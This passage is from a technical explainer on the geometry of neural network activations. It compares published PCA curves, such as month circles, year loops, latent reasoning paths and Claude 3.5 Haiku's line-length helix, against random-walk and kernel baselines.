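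Di Sipio and colleagues read the results as evidence that the space of activations is curved, by analogy with general relativity. But a path can also double back in a flat space. The paper's text gives every test a $p$-value below 0.005, but its table lists a $p$-value of 1.00 for the small DeBERTaV3 model, whose ratio of length to distance was slightly below the null.

The random paths also help determine the right baseline for a PCA plot. For $N$ equal perpendicular steps, the ratio is $\sqrt N$. The random paths for the base-size DeBERTa model have a ratio of 2.63, equivalent to about 7 equal steps, although the model has 12 layers. A few large updates dominate its path, so an arch calculated from 12 equal steps would be the wrong baseline.

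Another experiment in the same paper compares paths at the same layers, so the order of the layers can't explain its result. It follows the word "bank" in sentences such as "They went to the river bank yesterday", with and without "river". The control deletes a word that doesn't settle the meaning of "bank", such as "yesterday". Across 50 sets of sentences in BERT, deleting the informative word moved the path by an average of 10.2 units, compared with 4.5 for the control word.

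Context clearly changes the path, though the control is imperfect. In the example, deleting "river" also moves "bank" one place towards the start of the sentence, which changes the position information BERT receives, while deleting "yesterday" leaves "bank" where it was. The experiment shows only that the paths separate, which could also happen in a flat space.

### Averaging over many prompts

Averaging activations over many prompts before plotting a path, which researchers often do to cancel noise, doesn't remove the arch. The average of 100 independent random walks is another random walk with steps a tenth as long. The fraction of variance each component explains doesn't depend on scale, so PC1 still explains 61% of the averaged path's variance and PC2 explains 15%.

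Running one PCA on all the prompts' paths together need not produce a common arch. For example, if 100 prompts start from the same activations and their updates have nothing in common, each path goes in its own directions and no component explains more than about 0.8% of the variance.

Now suppose that a quarter of each update's squared length comes from a part that all the prompts share. In the pooled PCA, the shared part forms an arch on PC1 and PC2, which explain about 6% and 1.5% of the variance. Averaging the same 100 prompts removes nearly all of the individual movement, and the two components again explain the usual 61% and 15%. An averaged plot can therefore show a clean arch even when three quarters of each update's squared length is specific to the individual prompt.

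Averaging can also create a curve that no single prompt follows. Suppose each prompt's activations stay at a point A, jump to B and later jump to C, with the jumps at different layers for different prompts. Each path visits only three points, but the average drifts gradually from A towards B and turns towards C before reaching B, so it looks like a smooth arch.

In other cases averaging hides real movement. If every prompt's path veers off in the middle layers but each in its own direction, averaging 100 prompts shrinks these detours to a tenth of their size and leaves the shared movement intact. Plotting some individual paths next to the average would reveal both problems.

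### Reasoning steps without words

Some language models can reason for several steps without writing any words, by feeding their own activations back in as the next input. In *Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems*, Duraipandian, Boyane and colleagues (2026) studied two versions of GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) trained to do this, one with a method called COCONUT and the other with one called CODI. Both models took six reasoning steps on each of 8,792 school mathematics problems. They report "structured, non-random dynamics", in which CODI settles like a stable system and COCONUT expands like an unstable one.

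Duraipandian and colleagues did not compare the paths with random ones, and simple random processes reproduce several of the signs they rely on. One measure is the cosine between consecutive displacements, which was mostly negative for CODI. They read negative values as a path that reverses direction. A random walk gives 0, but states with no connection to one another give a negative value. If $z_1$, $z_2$ and $z_3$ are independent and scattered evenly around a centre at a typical distance $r$, then

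$$\cos(z_3-z_2,\;z_2-z_1)\approx\frac{-\,r^2}{\sqrt{2r^2}\,\sqrt{2r^2}}=-\frac12,$$

because $z_2$ appears in both displacements with opposite signs. Mostly negative values could thus mean that successive steps have little to do with each other.

Their measure of stability has a similar weakness. In chaos theory, a Lyapunov exponent measures how fast two nearby paths separate. The paper instead uses the logarithm of the ratio between the lengths of consecutive displacements along a single path, which shows only whether the steps are getting longer or shorter. COCONUT has one short displacement, between its second and third steps, after which the measure rises sharply. The paper interprets the short displacement as possible premature convergence and the rise as a phase of exploration. One short displacement followed by one of ordinary length would produce this pattern.

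COCONUT's states also start close together and spread out by the last step. Independent random walks from a common starting point spread apart in proportion to the square root of the number of steps, so only faster growth would suggest instability.

In PCA plots that combine all the problems, PC1 separates early steps from late ones in CODI, and PC2 does so in COCONUT. The average path for problems that COCONUT answered correctly almost coincides with the average for those it got wrong. Duraipandian and colleagues conclude that the main axes reflect the stage of reasoning and can't separate right answers from wrong ones, as expected if the axes capture only the order of the steps. But averaging over thousands of problems could hide individual differences that do affect the answer.

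Adding random noise to the inputs gives better evidence. At the two lower noise levels, paths that led to wrong answers moved further from their original course than paths that led to right ones. The order of the steps can't produce this difference, because the test compares the same steps with each other. The evidence on path length is less clear. The appendix reports slightly longer paths for correct answers in both models, but the discussion says that shorter paths lead to correct answers in CODI.

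Whether the reasoning steps affect the answer is a separate question, and testing it requires an intervention. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) disrupted the steps while models were answering and found that the effect varied by task and model family. Where the effect was large, the steps could override a corrupted prompt and steer the model to the right answer. In general, however, restoring activations at the prompt recovered the answer better than restoring them at the reasoning steps. If disrupting the steps barely changes a model's answers, the shape of the path through them can't explain those answers.

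*Reasoning emerges from constrained inference manifolds in large language models* (2026) claims more broadly that reasoning paths collapse onto low-dimensional surfaces in all the models it examined. Each path follows the activations of one layer as the model processes text. The running-sum argument doesn't apply directly, because each new word starts from its own initial activations. But low dimensionality is still weak evidence, since a plain random walk also produces it. The paper also reports low dimensionality across different stimuli. Running the same analysis on text that calls for no reasoning would help show whether the result is specific to reasoning or applies to the models' activations in general.

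### Prompt compression

In experiments by Tarasov and colleagues, each point on a path is an input vector that makes a model reproduce one more token of a text than the previous point does. The number of components needed to explain 99% of the variance depends heavily on how many points the path has.

In one experiment they added several tokens at each stage instead of one. SmolLM2-1.7B could still reproduce about 340 to 370 tokens, but it reached them in fewer stages, and the number of components fell. The last column gives the number for equal perpendicular steps with the same number of stages:

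| Tokens added per stage | Stages | Components for 99% of variance | Same, for perpendicular steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 334 | 33 | 59 |
| 4 | 84 | 27 | 45 |
| 16 | 23 | 16 | 19 |
| 32 | 11 or 12 | 10 | 10 or 11 |

With one token per stage, the real path was clearly more concentrated than the null. With 32 tokens per stage, it was no more concentrated than any path with so few points. With 128 tokens per stage, the average fell to 2.4 components, but the path had only two or three completed stages.

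At the same learning rate, larger Llama models needed more components, with an average of 44 for the model with 1 billion parameters, 62 for 3 billion and 74 for 8 billion. Perpendicular steps would need 60 or 61 in each case, so the smallest model needed fewer than this null predicts, the middle one about as many and the largest more. In one path of 1,000 stages from the largest model, PC1 and PC2 also explained less of the variance than they would for a long random walk, 65.7% compared with 76%.

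The optimizer also affects this, not just the model. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama, raising the learning rate a hundredfold, from its lowest setting to its highest, increased the number of components from 41 to 187. The same model can therefore fall on either side of the null depending on how the optimizer moves. The high counts are probably due to large steps that partly undo one another, because these add fast patterns that a plain walk has little of.

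Tarasov and colleagues similarly conclude that the path is low-dimensional but the set of possible solutions is wide and high-dimensional. When they started from the same point with different learning rates, they reached equally good vectors that were far apart and nearly perpendicular.

### Diffusion sampling

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing it in stages. In the deterministic version, only the starting noise is random, and the partly finished images form a smooth path. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found in *Geometric Regularity in Deterministic Sampling of Diffusion-based Generative Models* that these paths all have nearly the same "boomerang" shape. They sampled 5,000 paths, each with 100 steps, from models trained on the labelled photo collections CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and from the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion.

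The paths were almost straight. For ImageNet, they strayed at most about 30 from the line joining their ends, which were about 8,800 apart, a ratio of 0.34%. A long random walk in many dimensions strays from the line joining its ends by up to half the distance between them, so it describes these paths very poorly.

Much of the straightness follows from the equation that the sampler solves. Let $x$ be the partly finished image, $\sigma$ the noise level and $r$ the model's current estimate of the finished image. Then

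$$\frac{dx}{d\sigma}=\frac{x-r}{\sigma}.$$

If the model's estimate $r$ never changed, $x-r$ would shrink in proportion to $\sigma$ and the path would run straight to $r$. The path bends only while $r$ changes. A 64-by-64 colour image has 12,288 numbers, and the starting noise has a standard deviation of 80 in each, so the noise vector has a length of about $80\sqrt{12288}\approx 8{,}870$. This is almost exactly the length of the whole path, so nearly all the movement is the removal of the starting noise.

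To study the small bend, Chen and colleagues removed the direction that joins the two ends and ran PCA on what was left. Two components explained about 85% of the variance. Removing that direction brings the last position back to the first, so the right baseline is a random walk treated the same way, rather than the plain walk with its 76%. The treated walk has the same Gram matrix as a long closed staircase, so its PCA projection is a circle, and the first two components explain 61% of the variance, split equally between them. The measured 85% is well above this baseline, but any smooth path would be expected to exceed 61%.

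The similarity between paths is weaker evidence than it appears, because Chen and colleagues rotated the paths to line them up before plotting them. Random walks with the same step sizes would also match after rotation, because in many dimensions their steps are nearly perpendicular to one another, which gives all the walks nearly the same shape.

The details of the shape are harder to explain by order alone. About the first 80% of each path is nearly straight before it bends, and the twist out of a flat plane peaks at a noise level of about 4 for ImageNet. A staircase of equal steps has the same geometry at every step, so it doesn't explain why the bend comes at a particular noise level. Chen and colleagues measured the bending from the path's curvature and torsion, not from the turning point of a component.

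They also used the shape of the common curve to choose where the sampler takes its steps. They report better images with this schedule, especially when the sampler can run the network only 5 to 10 times per image.

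## How word co-occurrence gives language models sinusoidal geometry

The points in a plot can also be words whose meanings have an order, such as months or years. PCA on a language model's activations gives a circle for the twelve months and an open, rippled curve for years. Karkada and colleagues, whose formulas for the exponential kernel appeared earlier, trace both shapes to how often words appear near each other in text.

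### From word counts to a kernel

A word embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word. Methods such as word2vec learn embeddings by pulling together the lists of words that often appear close to each other. Let $P_{ij}$ be the probability that a pair of nearby words consists of words $i$ and $j$, and $P_i$ the overall frequency of word $i$. If words appeared independently of one another, $P_{ij}$ would equal $P_iP_j$. The matrix

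$$M^\star_{ij}=\frac{P_{ij}-P_iP_j}{\tfrac12(P_{ij}+P_iP_j)}$$

measures how far each pair departs from this. It is 0 for a pair that appears together as often as chance predicts and 0.67 for a pair that does so twice as often, and it always lies between −2 and 2. For most pairs it is close to the logarithm of $P_{ij}/P_iP_j$, which linguists call pointwise mutual information.

Earlier work by Karkada and others showed that word2vec approximately learns the leading eigenvectors of $M^\star$, each multiplied by the square root of its eigenvalue's absolute value. If the eigenvalues are all positive and the embeddings have enough dimensions, the inner product of two words' embeddings is their entry in $M^\star$. PCA scores are likewise scaled eigenvectors of the Gram matrix of inner products. A PCA plot of the months then depends only on the 12 × 12 block of $M^\star$ for the months.

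Karkada and colleagues then assume that the co-occurrence of two months, relative to chance, depends only on the time between them, so January and March are as closely associated as June and August. This assumption, which they call translation symmetry, makes the block a table of kernel values. Months form a closed ordering and years form an open ordering, so their components are the two sets of waves derived earlier.

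To check the assumption, they counted word pairs in the English Wikipedia of November 2023, which came to 2.72 billion words after they restricted the vocabulary to the 25,000 most common. They included pairs at most 16 places apart and gave closer pairs more weight. The association between two months fell off with the time between them almost exactly as an exponential kernel predicts, once they wrapped the kernel around the year to account for the fact that a mention of January near April may refer to the January before or the one after. Only the association of a month with itself did not fit. Changing the diagonal by a constant adds the same amount to every eigenvalue and leaves the eigenvectors unchanged, so this misfit doesn't affect the shape of the components.

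The association between years also decayed exponentially, but it became negative for distant years, which appear together less often than chance predicts. An exponential kernel minus a constant describes this pattern, and centring removes the constant.

The simplifying assumption of positive eigenvalues fails for real text, where about half of the eigenvalues of $M^\star$ are negative. The embeddings then reproduce the matrix with the signs of those eigenvalues flipped, so the theory usually gets the overall size of the curve wrong, though it predicts the frequencies and relative sizes of the components well.

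### The predicted curves and the real ones

Let $x$ run from −1 to 1 over the year. The predicted coordinates of a month are

$$\big(a_1\cos\pi x,\;a_1\sin\pi x,\;a_2\cos2\pi x,\;a_2\sin2\pi x,\;\dots\big),$$

where the sizes $a_n$ depend on the reach of the kernel, as before. The first two coordinates draw the circle. Because $\cos2\pi x=\cos^2\pi x-\sin^2\pi x$, the third is

$$\text{PC3}=\frac{a_2}{a_1^2}\left(\text{PC1}^2-\text{PC2}^2\right),$$

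which is a saddle. Researchers had already noticed that months lie on a shape like a potato crisp when they plot three components. The third dimension adds no information about the months, since the position on the circle determines it.

For calendar years, the predicted curve is an open loop whose components go through a fractional number of periods, as in the earlier table of reaches. A two-dimensional plot shows only the loop, and a third component adds the ripples.

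The Wikipedia embeddings match these predictions. Years from 1700 to 2020 trace Lissajous curves for any pair of components, and so do the 365 days of the year when each date counts as a single word. But Karkada and colleagues computed the embeddings from $M^\star$ and fitted the kernel to it too, so this agreement confirms only that a symmetric exponential kernel summarizes the counts well.

Gemma 2 2B, a Google language model with two billion parameters, is a harder test because it was trained to predict the next piece of text, and its activations were not built from a table of word pairs. Its activations formed the same open loop for prompts such as "In the year 1776" and the circle for prompts naming the months. This is good evidence that the geometry of large models follows the same rule. It is weaker evidence that co-occurrence counts are the cause, since anything that makes neighbouring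 years similar would produce nearly the same curve. Showing that they are the cause would require training a language model on text with altered statistics.

The real curves deviate from the prediction in ways that reflect more than the order of the months or years. The Wikipedia curve for years has kinks at the two world wars because unusually many articles discuss those years. "May" falls off the circle of months because it is also a verb, and Karkada and colleagues left it out when they computed the components. Gemma also misplaces "May" when the prompt is just the name of the month, but in a sentence about months the distortion fades from layer to layer. Gemma tokenizes years one digit at a time, so its activations for 1735, 1835 and 1935 are similar, which a kernel that decays steadily with distance in time can't explain.

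The same effect appears for places on a map. For the 48 contiguous American states, the researchers replaced the real co-occurrence counts with a similarity that decays exponentially with distance on the map. The leading components of this artificial table were gradients and other slow variations across the country, much like those in the maps of human genes. Wikipedia embeddings, a text-embedding model and Gemma all gave similar patterns. For Gemma, they first had to discard a component that only separated states with two-token names, such as New York, from the rest.

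The sinusoids are part of the embeddings, but they arise because the items have an order and become less similar the farther apart they are in that order, just as the arch of a random walk does. A circle of months or a rippled curve of years shows that the network learned their order from text. The shape alone is not evidence of a module that computes with dates.

### Reading a position off the waves

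Karkada and colleagues also explain why a linear probe, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of activations, can recover a year from its embedding. The probe has to approximate a straight line with a sum of waves. On a closed ordering, the best approximation to the line $x$ with $R$ sines is the first $R$ terms of its Fourier series, and the $n$th sine accounts for a share $6/(\pi^2n^2)$ of the variance of $x$. The remaining squared error is about $6/(\pi^2R)$ of that variance.

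If a hundred years were arranged in a circle, a probe with one sine and cosine pair would typically miss the correct year by 18 years, and one with ten pairs by 7. Adding components improves the estimate slowly, and on a two-dimensional map the squared error falls only in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of components.

Years are easier to decode than a cyclic ordering because there is no sudden jump from the last year to the first. For a long staircase of perpendicular steps, PC1 alone would place each of a hundred years to within about 3.5 years. The team tested the rule on Wikipedia embeddings for about 120 years starting in 1900, training probes on a random 60 and testing them on the rest. They report that the error fell at the predicted rate until the probe had as many components as training years. The probe then fitted the training years exactly and failed on the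 others, as unregularised probes usually do.

A linear probe can thus recover years from a curved path, so its success is not evidence that the network has a separate straight direction for time.

### Erasing the link between months

To test whether the circle depends on how often months appear together, as the explanation so far assumes, Karkada and colleagues set the co-occurrence of every pair of months to exactly what chance would give, which fills their block of $M^\star$ with zeros. They then computed 1,000-dimensional embeddings from the altered matrix. The months still formed a circle in the correct order, again with "May" left out, and the inner products of their embeddings closely matched the erased co-occurrences.

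Their abstract describes this as removing all sentences in which two months co-occur. That would be a harsher test, because it would also remove some of the links between months and other words. Chiang and colleagues did delete sentences in an earlier study of word analogies such as king and queen, and the analogies still held.

The months keep their arrangement because of their co-occurrence with the rest of the vocabulary. "Ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" more often near "August". In the altered matrix, a month's row has zeros for the other months but still records its co-occurrence with thousands of other words, which is similar for neighbouring months. Kendall's second pass over the Münsingen graves used the same kind of indirect similarity.

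Karkada and colleagues turn this into a model with a hidden variable, the time of year $t$. Each word has a favourite time $t_i$, and its probability rises and falls around it:

$$P(i\mid t)=P(i)\,\big(1+g(t-t_i)\big),$$

where $g$ peaks at zero and averages to zero over the year. If words are independent once the time of year is fixed, averaging over $t$ gives

$$P_{ij}=P_iP_j\big(1+\tilde K(t_i-t_j)\big),$$

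where $\tilde K$ is the average of $g(u)\,g(u+t_i-t_j)$ over the year. The symmetry that they first had to assume now follows from the model, and it holds for every seasonal word.

Suppose the association between two words is $c$ times the cosine of the angle between them on the yearly circle. With $N$ words spread evenly through the year, the two leading eigenvalues of the association matrix are each $cN/2$. The block of associations among the twelve months contributes at most $6c$. With 1,000 seasonal words, the leading eigenvalues are $500c$, so the leading eigenvectors barely change when that block is erased.

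The embedding dimension matters because the erased block is still in the matrix, as 144 zeros. In the idealised theory, embeddings with as many dimensions as there are words would reproduce every entry, including these zeros. Shorter embeddings keep only the strong patterns that many words share, so they lose the details of the block.

The team then checked that seasonal words produce the months' order. Embeddings computed from only the twelve months and ten strongly seasonal words still put the months in order, although the months' own block was zero. Replacing the seasonal words with the number words "one" to "seventeen" destroyed the order. Adding more helper words reduced the error, and seasonal words reduced it faster than random ones. The seasonal words were expected to work because the team had picked them for their association with the months, so the failure of the number words is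 the useful control.

Real words differ in many ways besides season. In an extension of the model, words also have yes-or-no attributes such as gender or royalty, and each attribute adds its own eigenvector at right angles to the seasonal waves. The circle remains, and it can appear even in a PCA of the whole vocabulary if the seasonal waves are strong enough.

### Networks trained on items and graphs

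Ordinary text isn't needed for any of this. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, studied networks with two layers of weights and no nonlinear steps. Such a network receives an item, such as a canary, and learns to predict its properties, such as the ability to fly. The hidden layer's representation of item $i$ along pattern $\alpha$ is

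$$h_i^\alpha=\sqrt{a_\alpha}\,v_i^\alpha,$$

where $v^\alpha$ is a singular vector of the table that links items to properties. The strength $a_\alpha$ grows during training until it reaches the singular value $s_\alpha$.

This is again a scaled eigenvector, so items on a ring whose properties depend only on their position must get a circular code. Karkada and colleagues credit that result to the same work. The theory also implies that the time needed to learn a pattern is roughly proportional to $1/s_\alpha$, so the slow waves, which have the largest singular values, are learned first. If the singular values fall as $1/k^2$, the second wave takes about four times as long to learn as the first.

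Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, trained transformers to memorise which nodes of a graph are neighbours. The networks arranged the embeddings so that nodes far apart in the graph were also far apart in embedding space, even for pairs that never appeared together in training. A network could also have stored the neighbours as a lookup table, with an arbitrary embedding for each node. In a simpler model without intermediate layers, the arrangement followed the eigenvectors of the graph's Laplacian, the matrix that gave the cosines of the random walk.

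Noroozizadeh and colleagues also give an indirect argument that networks use this geometry, and it is stronger evidence than a plot. In one of their tasks, several long paths branch out from a central node, and the network must name the whole path to a given end point. It sees every link during training but never the complete paths to the end points in the test. If the network looked up one link at a time, the first step of the answer would be very hard to learn, because it depends on every link in the path. The networks succeeded on large graphs, and Noroozizadeh and colleagues attribute this to the geometry, because a node's position already indicates its branch.

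They don't know why the network learns the geometry rather than the lookup table. The geometry appeared even though the network wasn't trained on paths and had enough dimensions, and it was no more compact than the table. They warn that a visualisation can't show how much of the global structure a network has learned, and recommend examining the inner products directly.

### Shapes formed by a prompt

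A language model can form such shapes while it reads. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, assigned unrelated words such as "apple" and "bird" to the nodes of a graph and gave Llama-3.1-8B a long list of words produced by walking from neighbour to neighbour. The model had to continue with a valid next word. They averaged the activations for each word over the latest 50 positions and ran PCA. With enough context, the plot showed a grid when the graph was a square grid and a ring when the graph was a ring.

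To measure this without a plot, they used the Dirichlet energy, the sum of squared distances between the activations of neighbouring words. It fell as the context grew and reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to climb quickly. They also proved that if the activations minimise this energy without collapsing, the first two components must be the smoothest patterns on the graph. For a row of points, the Dirichlet energy is the same sum of squared differences that made smooth patterns come first in a random walk.

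The plotted grid was wide in the middle and narrow at the edges. Park and colleagues attribute this to the walk, which visits central nodes more often. But their theorem predicts some narrowing even if the model sees every word equally often. On a 4 × 4 grid, the patterns that vary most slowly are cosines, so the middle gap between rows is about 1.4 times as wide as the outer ones. Karkada and colleagues found similar distortion at the edges in a grid built from an exponential kernel.

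In another experiment, the words were the days of the week in a scrambled ring. The usual weekday circle stayed on PC1 and PC2, and the scrambled ring appeared on PC3 and PC4. This second ring may not come from the prompt, because the usual weekday order also produces one. For seven items on a circle, the next pair of waves goes round twice and places days that are three apart next to each other. A scrambled order that linked such days would appear on PC3 and PC4 even if the model had ignored the prompt. A random order would rarely match this pattern exactly, but Park and colleagues note that the new links draw a star on the weekday circle, as links between days three apart would. Running the same PCA on prompts without the scrambled ring would show whether the second ring depends on the prompt. In either case, the model learned the new links, since its accuracy on the task rose with context.

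The ICLR blogpost *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* offers a simpler account of both the accuracy and the grid. In these circuits, a previous-token head copies information about each word into the next position, and an induction head uses it to find which word followed the current one earlier in the walk. Consecutive words in the walk are always neighbours, so repeating an earlier continuation always gives a valid answer.

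The post tested this on the 4 × 4 grid by switching off attention heads, the parts of the network that move information between positions:

| Heads switched off | Accuracy | Grid in the PCA plot |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 0.90 | clear |
| 32 random heads | about 0.85 | not reported |
| 32 strongest induction heads | about 0.40 | still there |
| 32 strongest previous-token heads | about 0.30 | disrupted |

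In the third row, the grid survived while the model lost more than half of its accuracy, so the grid alone is not enough to solve the task.

A toy calculation in the post shows where the grid could come from. Each of the 16 words starts with a random vector of 4,096 numbers, to which the average of its neighbours' vectors is added. After this one step, PCA shows a clear grid. On a ring of $n$ words, the same step multiplies a wave with $k$ cycles around the ring by $1+\cos(2\pi k/n)$, so slow waves grow and fast ones shrink. With ten words, the first two components each hold 30% of the variance, and plotting them against each other gives a circle. The mechanism is the same as in Shinn's smoothed noise, except that attention heads do the smoothing.

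ICLR Blogposts concedes that the toy model leaves out most of what a real network does. The toy model also doesn't explain why the grid appears only after many words, even though the previous-token heads work from the start. Karkada and colleagues suggest another mechanism, in which the language model computes something like a co-occurrence table from the prompt. The final plot can't be used to tell which mechanism produced it, because both give neighbouring words similar representations.

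Evidence on whether the model uses the grid is mixed. Park and colleagues report in an appendix that changing activations along the leading components makes the model worse at choosing valid next words. They call this analysis preliminary, and the change may disturb the word's identity as well as its place in the grid. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) asked models to choose a next word several tokens after the walk ended. The models had trouble using what they had learned, and ICLR Blogposts describes the representations as largely "inert".

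### When a circle has another cause

Correlated words do not always produce a circle, but the names of the twelve months did in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026). Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues trained autoencoders, networks that compress their input and then reconstruct it, on records of which of 10,000 common words occurred in a stretch of Wikipedia text. PCA of the raw data for the months gave a circle, and so did PCA of the weights of a network that compressed the 10,000 entries to 1,000 numbers. The circle helped the network compress the input because, when "December" is present, the overlap between its direction and that of "Christmas" helps to reconstruct "Christmas".

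Networks with more hidden dimensions gave each month its own direction, and the circle disappeared. The first ten Roman numerals kept their ordered arrangement up to a larger size. In a smaller experiment with twelve artificial features correlated in a ring, the network used a circle with fewer than six hidden dimensions, pairs of opposite directions with six to ten, and twelve separate directions with twelve. The network's geometry therefore reflects the order in the data, and the similarity that declines with distance, only if the training objective rewards keeping them. Word embeddings keep the circle at any size because they have to reproduce the similarities, while an autoencoder has to reproduce only the words.

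Prieto and colleagues also built a case in which co-occurrence can't be the cause. They trained a network to predict the compass direction from one American city to another, for example that Seattle is north-west of Denver. Every pair of cities appeared only once, so no two cities were correlated. A linear probe still recovered the coordinates of cities left out of the probe's training, with an $R^2$ of 0.98, and plotting the cities along the probe's directions gave a map of the country. The network learned this map because the task requires coordinates.

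An intervention confirmed that the network relied on this geometry. Accuracy fell from 98% to 93% when the researchers kept only the directions that carry the coordinates, and to 22% when they removed those directions instead. A similar result held for the circles in a network trained on modular addition.

Prieto and colleagues propose to tell the two cases apart by checking whether a shape matches how its features co-occur in the data. The experiment with the erased months complicates this check, because months that never co-occur can still form a circle if they appear near enough of the same other words. A match also would not rule out that the model uses the shape, since a language model could acquire the circle of months from word counts and later learn to add months with it.

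## Years, numbers and character counts as curves with two ends

Word co-occurrence can produce a curve for years because every year has a written name. Language models also need the number of characters so far on a line, which no word represents. Source code, emails and court rulings often have a fixed maximum line width, and a model can predict where such a line breaks only by tracking how long it already is. Models read text as tokens, which don't explicitly include their length in characters.

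### The length of a line in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2025), Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic studied how the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku solves this problem. They removed the line breaks from a collection of prose and rewrapped it at maximum widths from 15 to 150 characters. They then averaged the activations of an early layer over all tokens at the same distance from the last line break, which gave 150 points, one for each character count. Six principal components held 95% of the variance, and in the first three the points formed a twisting curve that resembled a helix.

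Most of this follows from order alone. A path of 150 positions joined by equal perpendicular steps has 91% of its variance in six components. Its first three components also look like a twisted wire when plotted together, but each has a different frequency. In a true helix, two components share a frequency and a third rises steadily.

The 95% is a share of the variance between averages, so it doesn't say how closely individual activations follow the curve.

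Gurnee and colleagues also trained a classifier to recognise each count from the activations, which gave a second set of points, 150 probe vectors. Six components held 82% of the variance of these vectors. An exponential kernel with a length scale of about 45 characters gives the same figure, so 82% isn't evidence of a special shape either.

The curve does reflect more than the order of the counts. The probes respond to wider ranges as the count grows, which Gurnee and colleagues call dilation and compare with how animals perceive numbers. A kernel that depends only on the difference between two counts doesn't predict this. It may happen because the model estimates the count by adding up token lengths, so errors accumulate along the line.

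### Why the curve ripples

With an exponential kernel, the similarity between two character counts falls steadily as they get further apart. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, however, it falls below zero and then rises above zero again. Gurnee and colleagues call this ringing, a signal-processing term for the wobble that follows a sharp pulse. They found it in the averaged activations, in the probe vectors and in the vectors of a sparse dictionary, which describes each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large set.

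Their explanation starts with 150 positions around a circle, each similar to its closest neighbours and unrelated to all the others. Representing this exactly takes about 150 dimensions. Because the similarity table is circulant, its eigenvectors are waves, and the best approximation in five dimensions keeps only the constant and the waves that go round once or twice. If the original similarity is very narrow, these waves have almost equal weight, and two positions separated by an angle $\theta$ have similarity

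$$\frac{1+2\cos\theta+2\cos2\theta}{5}.$$

| Angle between positions | Intended similarity | Similarity in five dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 1 |
| 72° | 0 | 0 |
| 104° | 0 | −0.25 |
| 144° | 0 | 0 |
| 180° | 0 | 0.20 |

The similarities between the probe vectors ripple because the high-frequency waves are missing. In an ordinary PCA plot the analyst drops those waves, but here the ripples appear before anyone projects the vectors onto a few components, so they come from the representation, which uses few dimensions for many counts.

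A simulation that used no eigenvectors gave the same result. Gurnee and colleagues placed 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions, ordered them in a loop, and made each one attract its six nearest neighbours on either side and repel the rest. The points settled into a rippled curve.

The ripples therefore need only ordered items, a similarity that fades quickly with distance, and too few dimensions to reproduce that similarity exactly. Gurnee and colleagues describe rippled curves as optimal, which is correct for approximating the chosen similarity table in a fixed number of dimensions. Applying this result to a trained network also requires assuming that training steers it towards such a table, which is reasonable for a task where the model has to tell nearby counts apart.

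The same account covers other reported shapes. The row and column numbers of tables lie on a curve like the seam of a baseball, the same saddle that the months form in three components. The average embeddings of tokens with 1 to 14 characters form a near-circle in the first two components, even though 14-character tokens are very different from one-character tokens. An ordering whose ends don't meet produces such a loop when similarity fades quickly along it. The first three components hold 70% of the variance for these token lengths, compared with 84% for 14 equal perpendicular steps, and similarity that fades faster would lower the share in this way.

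### How the network uses the count

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the model uses these directions by removing the leading components of the averaged activations from one early layer. The model's predictions became much worse where the next token was a line break and hardly changed elsewhere. As a baseline, they also removed the same number of random directions.

They then changed the count in a single prompt. The current line had 42 characters, the maximum width was about 50, and the next word, "aluminum", needed ten more with its space and full stop, so the correct continuation was a line break. They subtracted the average activation for the true count and added the average for another count, at the last two tokens in three early layers. Making this change within the six-dimensional space was enough to alter whether the model broke the line.

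This is strong evidence that the model uses the count, but it doesn't test the ripples, because swapping one average for another would work for any arrangement that gives each count its own point.

Attention heads provide better evidence that the shape matters. The model stores the width of earlier lines at the line-break tokens, also as a curve. Gurnee and colleagues found heads whose weights rotate one curve relative to the other, so that a character count lines up with a slightly larger width. These heads attend strongly to the earlier line break when the current line is almost full, whatever the width.

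Waves make this possible with a fixed matrix. If a position $\theta$ has the coordinates $\cos k\theta$ and $\sin k\theta$, then

$$\begin{pmatrix}\cos k(\theta+\varphi)\\ \sin k(\theta+\varphi)\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}\cos k\varphi&-\sin k\varphi\\ \sin k\varphi&\cos k\varphi\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}\cos k\theta\\ \sin k\theta\end{pmatrix},$$

and the matrix doesn't depend on $\theta$, so it moves every position forward by the same amount. If the count and the width were single numbers, a head could only multiply them, and the product would keep growing without a peak where the two match. Gurnee and colleagues point out that an arbitrary rippled curve has no such matrix. The exact argument needs a closed ordering, so it applies to line lengths only approximately, but the heads they measured do shift the curve along itself.

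One head can't measure the remaining space precisely, because its output is nearly the same for 5 remaining characters as for 17. The model combines several heads with different offsets, and together they produce a curve for the number of characters remaining. Two principal components capture 92% of the curve's variance.

Evidence from outside the plots supports the account. Some of the counting heads also attend to the characters "@@", which mark positions in files that list changes to code. Inserting "@@" into the prompt about aluminum drew these heads' attention away from the line break and disrupted the prediction, which originally had a probability of 0.79. Most of the 180 two-character insertions tested had a moderate effect. The few that severely disrupted the prediction mostly looked like code, and the size of the effect was correlated with how much attention the insertion drew away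 from the line break.

The line-length curve is therefore an ordering curve that the network uses. Order and too few dimensions explain its bend and ripples, and the interventions and attention heads show how the model uses them.

### Years of the twentieth century

The evidence for years is thinner. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) searched for features that need more than one dimension. They took a sparse dictionary for GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, and grouped dictionary vectors that pointed in similar directions. They then rebuilt individual activations from one group at a time and ran PCA on the reconstructions. For one group in layer 7, this showed the years of the twentieth century in order along what they describe as a circle.

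These points are individual activations, so the curve doesn't depend on averaging away noise. Rebuilding them has a similar effect, though, because it removes every dictionary vector outside the group.

The grouping also favours items whose similarity fades with distance along an order. In one version of the method, two dictionary vectors are linked if their similarity exceeds a threshold, and a group consists of all the vectors connected directly or through a chain of links. Vectors for 1905 and 1995 could share a group without resembling each other, because the intermediate years link them.

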